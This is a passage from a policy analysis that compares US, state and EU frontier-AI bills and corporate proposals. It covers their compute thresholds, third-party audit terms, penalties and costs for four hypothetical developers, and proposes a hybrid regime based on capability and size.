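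The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", so it covers D, but making D comply would be harder. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* found no reason for foreign companies to submit to American approval under Hassabis's plan except access to the American market. That access matters less to D once its weights are free to download.

### What happens if B's model is dangerous

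Suppose government testers find that B's model can help a novice make a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the compute threshold to cover it. The Secretary of Commerce couldn't issue an emergency order either, because those orders apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Section 9 of the bill stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. It defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model, so California couldn't impose these duties on B, even though the federal rules exempt B.

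Federal officials could still try to act under another law, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic, but the bill's time limits and hearings would not apply. The bill would therefore give the smallest developer the least oversight and, in an emergency, the least protection from arbitrary treatment.

Trahan's rewrite would let more protective state laws survive, so California could probably cover B if it chose to, but rules would vary more between states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, thinks inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is plausible for a company like B, which has few lawyers. Letting federal officials designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can, would address both problems better.

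### Audit terms

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's reported draft, the developer pays its own auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose the auditor, which leaves the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat.

The FRONTIER Act does more about this than Anthropic's draft seems to. An IVO would need a licence and would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't tone it down first. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to try to reproduce the findings, like the repeat readings in Gujarat. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved proved unsafe, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment, and adding that requirement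 would be an easy improvement.

Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs careful. A victim could sue one only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion because an IVO was careless could recover nothing from it. This immunity would help small auditors that could never insure against a catastrophe, but it would make the government's checks more important.

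The yearly audit in the large tier is weaker. Its auditor needs technical competence but no licence, and two clauses in the bill conflict on who may read the full report. One gives officials only a redacted copy on request, as in Illinois. The other requires developers to send the Under Secretary the full version of anything they redact. A drafter should keep the second clause.

The two bills also set different deadlines for an auditor to report an imminent risk. An IVO would have 72 hours from concluding that there is one. Anthropic's evaluators would reportedly have 72 hours from completing their assessment, so an evaluator who found the risk in the second week of a three-month assessment might have no duty to report it for ten more weeks.

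SB 53 requires no audit. The EU relies on the European Commission's power to demand access and appoint experts. The standards body Hassabis proposes would run the tests itself, so B would not have to hire an examiner.

### Effects on entry

B would pay nothing under SB 53, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's plan. If the EU's duties cost it $5 million a year, as assumed earlier, that would be 25% of its revenue. Hassabis's 30-day review might be a bigger problem than any fee. B spends about $8 million a month and earns less than $2 million, so a month's delay would cost it roughly five months' revenue.

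An exemption would still leave B with some disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers, and a cautious bank might treat the list as a mark of approval, as websites seem to have done with well-known vendors after the GDPR. B should be able to join the list voluntarily if it accepts the same checks.

D's yearly audit might cost $1 million or more, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately thorough one. That is about 0.5% of D's revenue, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. Fines under the FRONTIER Act would burden D far more than A. A developer that skipped its audit for a whole year could owe up to $365 million, which is nearly twice D's revenue but only 0.6% of A's. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead ties penalties to global revenue, which would deter A without bankrupting D.

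The direct cost of any of these plans is negligible for A and C. The FRONTIER Act would still be useful for companies of that size. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Capitol Releases, valued it for the insight it would give into laboratories and their internal use of models.

### A hybrid of capability and size

None of the five rules gives sensible results for all four developers. Under a hybrid rule, whether a developer has duties would depend on the capability of its models, and its size would affect how extensive the most expensive duties are and who pays for them.

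It would still need a simple screen to find models worth testing. B falls below both thresholds in the screen suggested earlier for light duties (10^26 operations or $1 billion a year in AI spending), so this screen needs lower ones.

| Duty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Notify the regulator and run its quick tests | Over 10^25 training operations, or over $50 million a year in AI spending |
| Publish a short report on the model and report incidents within 72 hours | A model less than twelve months behind the best, or one with a listed dangerous ability |
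| Full tests, safeguards against the listed ability, protection for the weights, and a limited audit of the model | A listed dangerous ability, at any size |
| A yearly audit of the whole company, including its internal models | A listed dangerous ability, and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

Public funds raised through a levy on developers would cover any cost of the third row above 1% of a company's revenue. The regulator could designate a model that the screen missed, and could raise or lower any threshold.

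Suppose the tests find a listed ability in models from A, B and D but not in C's. A and D would need a yearly audit of the whole company. B would need a limited audit of one model. If the tests, safeguards and audit cost $2 million, B would pay $200,000 and the levy would cover the other $1.8 million. C would notify the regulator and run the quick tests on each new model. If C's next model had the ability, C would move straight to the full audit.

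Every step after the screen depends on tests that can be wrong. A faulty benchmark or a poor harness could misclassify B's model, and B has less money than A to contest the result. The twelve-month trigger also keeps moving. The list of abilities limits the resulting damage, but only for dangers someone has thought to list.

The size condition creates a new weak point. A thief who wanted a dangerous model would probably try B before A, since B has fewer guards and no auditor examining the whole company. The hybrid therefore requires protection for the weights whatever the developer's size, and this could be the most expensive part of the plan. If good security cost B $5 million a year, the levy would have to cover $4.8 million of it. Twenty companies like B would need $96 million a year from the levy, and legislators might prefer to weaken the security requirement rather than raise that much.

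Developers could evade the spending test for the yearly audit through the relabelling and splitting described earlier. The hybrid is also more complicated than a single compute threshold, so developers would need lawyers to comply with it, and lawyers cost B proportionately more than A. The regulator could reduce that cost by telling each developer in writing which rows apply to it.

The screen would miss some models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, so a developer like Moonshot would have to notify the regulator only if its spending was high enough. The regulator could designate the model later, but by then the weights might be public. The hybrid has no better means of enforcement against D than the other plans do.

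The auditors may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that another federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet, and that it "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences". The hybrid is open to the same objection. A statute could partly answer it by phasing in the duties. Notification and incident reports could begin within months, since they need no auditor. The limited audits could follow once the regulator had tried its tests on models with known abilities, and the yearly company audits could start once enough auditors had passed its exam.
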